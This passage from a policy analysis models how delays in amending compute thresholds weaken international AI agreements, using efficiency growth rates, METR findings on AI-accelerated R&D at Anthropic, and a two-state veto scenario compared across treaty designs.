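Part of the disagreement is about what E should describe. Developers who copy an existing capability can train a smaller model on data generated by a stronger one. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. A threshold meant to stop small groups from reproducing a dangerous model has to allow for this fast catch-up. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a more capable model than exists today, the relevant rate may be lower. The calculations below use values of 3, 6 and 16 for E.

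### What a delay costs

Suppose the compute needed for a model of a given capability falls by a factor of E each year. If the parties take L years to change a threshold of T FLOP, then just before the change takes effect, the old threshold permits models that would have needed up to T × Eᴸ FLOP on the day a state proposed the change. The table gives Eᴸ for several values of L.

| Time from proposal to effect | E = 3 | E = 6 | E = 16 |
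|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| 6 months, within the range for an EU change to its threshold | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 12 months, slightly faster than any Montreal adjustment | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 months, the Novichok change | 6 | 20 | 100 |
| 33 months, a typical Montreal amendment including notice | 20 | 140 | 2,000 |

A threshold loosens by only 9 to 26 per cent in the 30 days that an unconfirmed emergency change lasts under MIRI's draft.

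In the 60-state agreement, one party proposed in March 2030 to cut the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Under majority adjustment, the cut took effect 15 months later. If E is 6, the new threshold then permitted what about 9 × 10²⁵ had permitted in March 2030, so the tenfold cut only just made up for the delay. Under tacit acceptance, the cut took effect in May 2032 at the earliest. By then, 10²⁵ permitted what about 5 × 10²⁶ had permitted in March 2030, so the new limit was looser in practice than the old one had been when the cut was proposed.

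If the parties know how long a change will take, they can compensate for the delay by dividing the threshold they want by Eᴸ. To get the effect that 10²⁵ would have had in March 2030, they would set the June 2031 threshold at about 10²⁴. This is a good reason to prefer a procedure with fixed deadlines, since nobody can predict when the fortieth ratification will arrive. But the correction depends on the estimate of E. If the parties assume 6 and the true value is 16, the new limit is 3.4 times too loose, and if the true value is 3, the limit is 2.4 times too strict. The threshold also becomes looser by a further factor of E between yearly revisions.

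### What breaks the formula

The formula treats E as constant, but E may be rising. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measured factor as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If efficiency gains came twice as fast, one year would bring two years of gains and E would be squared, rising from 3 to 9 or from 6 to 36.

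That would be drastic, but the evidence is thin. It concerns one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true factor between 1.3 and 3. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A strict limit might itself reduce E. Some improvements save more computation at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, switching to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers also need large experiments to find such improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest past advances could not simply be scaled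 up from small versions. Developers who could not train above a threshold would probably find fewer of them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, still expects AI to keep improving under a cap, through better data and algorithms.

A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses after training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The later model outperformed the earlier one with about a tenth of the training computation, but it costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers. Some of the apparent efficiency gain therefore came from shifting computation from training to use. Lowering the threshold faster would not fix this. The parties would need a separate limit on the computation used to run models, which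 a Montreal-style adjustment could not add.

### Noticing, agreeing and applying

So far, the lag in the formula has started with a proposal, but somebody first has to notice that the threshold is out of date. Governments and their experts then have to agree on a new figure, and national authorities have to apply it to developers.

Detecting a speed-up in AI progress takes months even under good conditions. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method could detect it within two to three months. The method also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so a government that wanted to block an update could fairly ask for more data. Public testers may also be late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay METR's measurements or make it skip some models.

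Fast procedures have even more trouble keeping pace with models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic has a warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic did not believe in August 2026 that its models had reached that point. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. The review came 16 weeks after 15 July, even though METR had better access than any international body has today. If E is 6, a threshold loosens by a factor of 1.7 in 16 weeks. None of the fast procedures shortens this delay, but regular reports by a technical body with access to unreleased models could.

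Fast procedures save the most time at the agreement stage, because a change doesn't have to wait for ratification or, under majority voting, for the last few governments to agree. Much of the remaining delay comes from meeting dates, as it did in the 407 days the parties took to adopt the Novichok change. A council that met every month could decide much sooner, unless a member with a veto was determined to block the change.

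The Novichok change took another 193 days to take effect, and some countries took years longer to update their laws. An AI agreement has an advantage because few companies train models near the threshold. A licensing law that referred to the current treaty figure could bind those companies on the day the figure changed. The parties would still have to decide what happens to training runs already under way. If they exempted those runs, a developer could start a 100-day run just before the change and keep training under the old limit for another three months.

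Finke reports that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the parties decided to lower a threshold because of a new American model, and the change took 12 months. Chinese developers would probably have matched the model before the new limit applied to them.

### One dispute under several designs

Suppose two states each have a veto over changes to an AI agreement. State A has the leading developers, and State B is behind and worries about what A will build. On 1 January 2030 they set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. E turns out to be 6, so a year later B proposes a cut to 1.7 × 10²⁴, which would restore the original effect. A keeps refusing.

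| Design | Threshold on 1 January 2032 | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 10²⁵ | A |
| Automatic sixfold cut every year | 2.8 × 10²³ | B |
| Emergency cut that expires after 30 days | 10²⁵ | A |
| Limit that lapses after two years unless both renew it | None | A |
| Permission for large training runs that lapses unless both renew it | No large runs allowed | Probably B |
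| General ban behind the threshold | 10²⁵, with the ban in dispute | Mostly A |

If the threshold can be changed only by consensus, in 2032 it permits what a threshold of 3.6 × 10²⁶ would have permitted at the signing. State A has broken no promise, but it has used its veto to let the limit weaken, as a state that expects to pull ahead has reason to do.

**Automatic tightening** reverses this, because the limit falls unless both states agree to stop it. The last CFC cut in the Montreal Protocol's original schedule had a similar default. A would foresee the problem and bargain for a slower formula, but even that would help B. If the states agreed to cut the limit threefold each year while E was 6, the limit would be four times too loose after two years, compared with 36 times under consensus only.

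The danger is a formula based on a bad forecast. If the threshold fell sixfold a year while E was only 3, it would be 32 times stricter than intended after five years, and B could veto a correction. The threshold would then be about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the estimate in MIRI's draft, the 16 chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites could do that much computation in about a day, so the limit would be very hard to police. Forecasts of E are poor even one year ahead. In December 2025, MIRI's team predicted the least computation needed to match a particular Chinese model by September 2026, and its 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier already seemed much too conservative. The parties could tie the formula to measured progress instead, but A and B would then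 dispute the measurements. A safer formula would have a floor, expire after a few years, and let a panel that neither state controls correct it within set bounds.

**An emergency cut** gives B a lower threshold for 30 days, after which A refuses to confirm the change and the old threshold returns. This helps if A is only slow to agree, or if test results shown to both governments in that month might change A's mind. It also interrupts a training run that would have finished within the 30 days. But it cannot overcome a firm refusal unless the body can reissue the cut every month, and A would be unlikely to sign an agreement that allowed this.

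**An expiry date** weakens B's position, because B must choose between an outdated limit and no limit. A can offer to renew at 10²⁵, or even ask for a higher figure. Finke considers a fixed term simple to verify and well supported by precedent, but warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to scale up. Companies can also concentrate their lobbying around the expiry date.

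If permission to train lapses instead of the limit, large runs stop in both countries until the two governments agree. A would lose more from a halt because it could no longer extend its lead, so it has a reason to negotiate. B could exploit this by demanding something unrelated, such as access to A's chips. The design also needs a way to enforce the halt. Finke assumes that states will have no technical way to stop each other's training, in which case A could keep training and accept the damage to its reputation.

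**A general ban** would make some systems illegal whatever the threshold. If A's developers use 10²⁵ FLOP in 2032 to build a system with a prohibited capability, B can accuse A of a violation, just as other governments could accuse Russia over a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. But B could test the system only after training, and only with A's cooperation. If both states must agree that a violation occurred, A could also block the finding. The ban would give B grounds to retaliate or rally other governments, but no direct way to stop the training run.

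Scher and colleagues back up their threshold differently, with a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence. If the ban worked, E would fall and the threshold would need fewer updates, so A would gain less by blocking updates. They propose to check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. An algorithmic breakthrough is much easier to hide than a data centre, so B would have to trust A more under the research ban than under the compute limit.

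Under all of these designs, either state can threaten to leave. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a leading-edge AI data centre so far took about that long and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one. A short notice period makes automatic tightening easier for A to accept, since a formula that turned out badly would bind it for only four more months. It also weakens the formula as a restraint, because A can leave just when the limit begins to constrain it.
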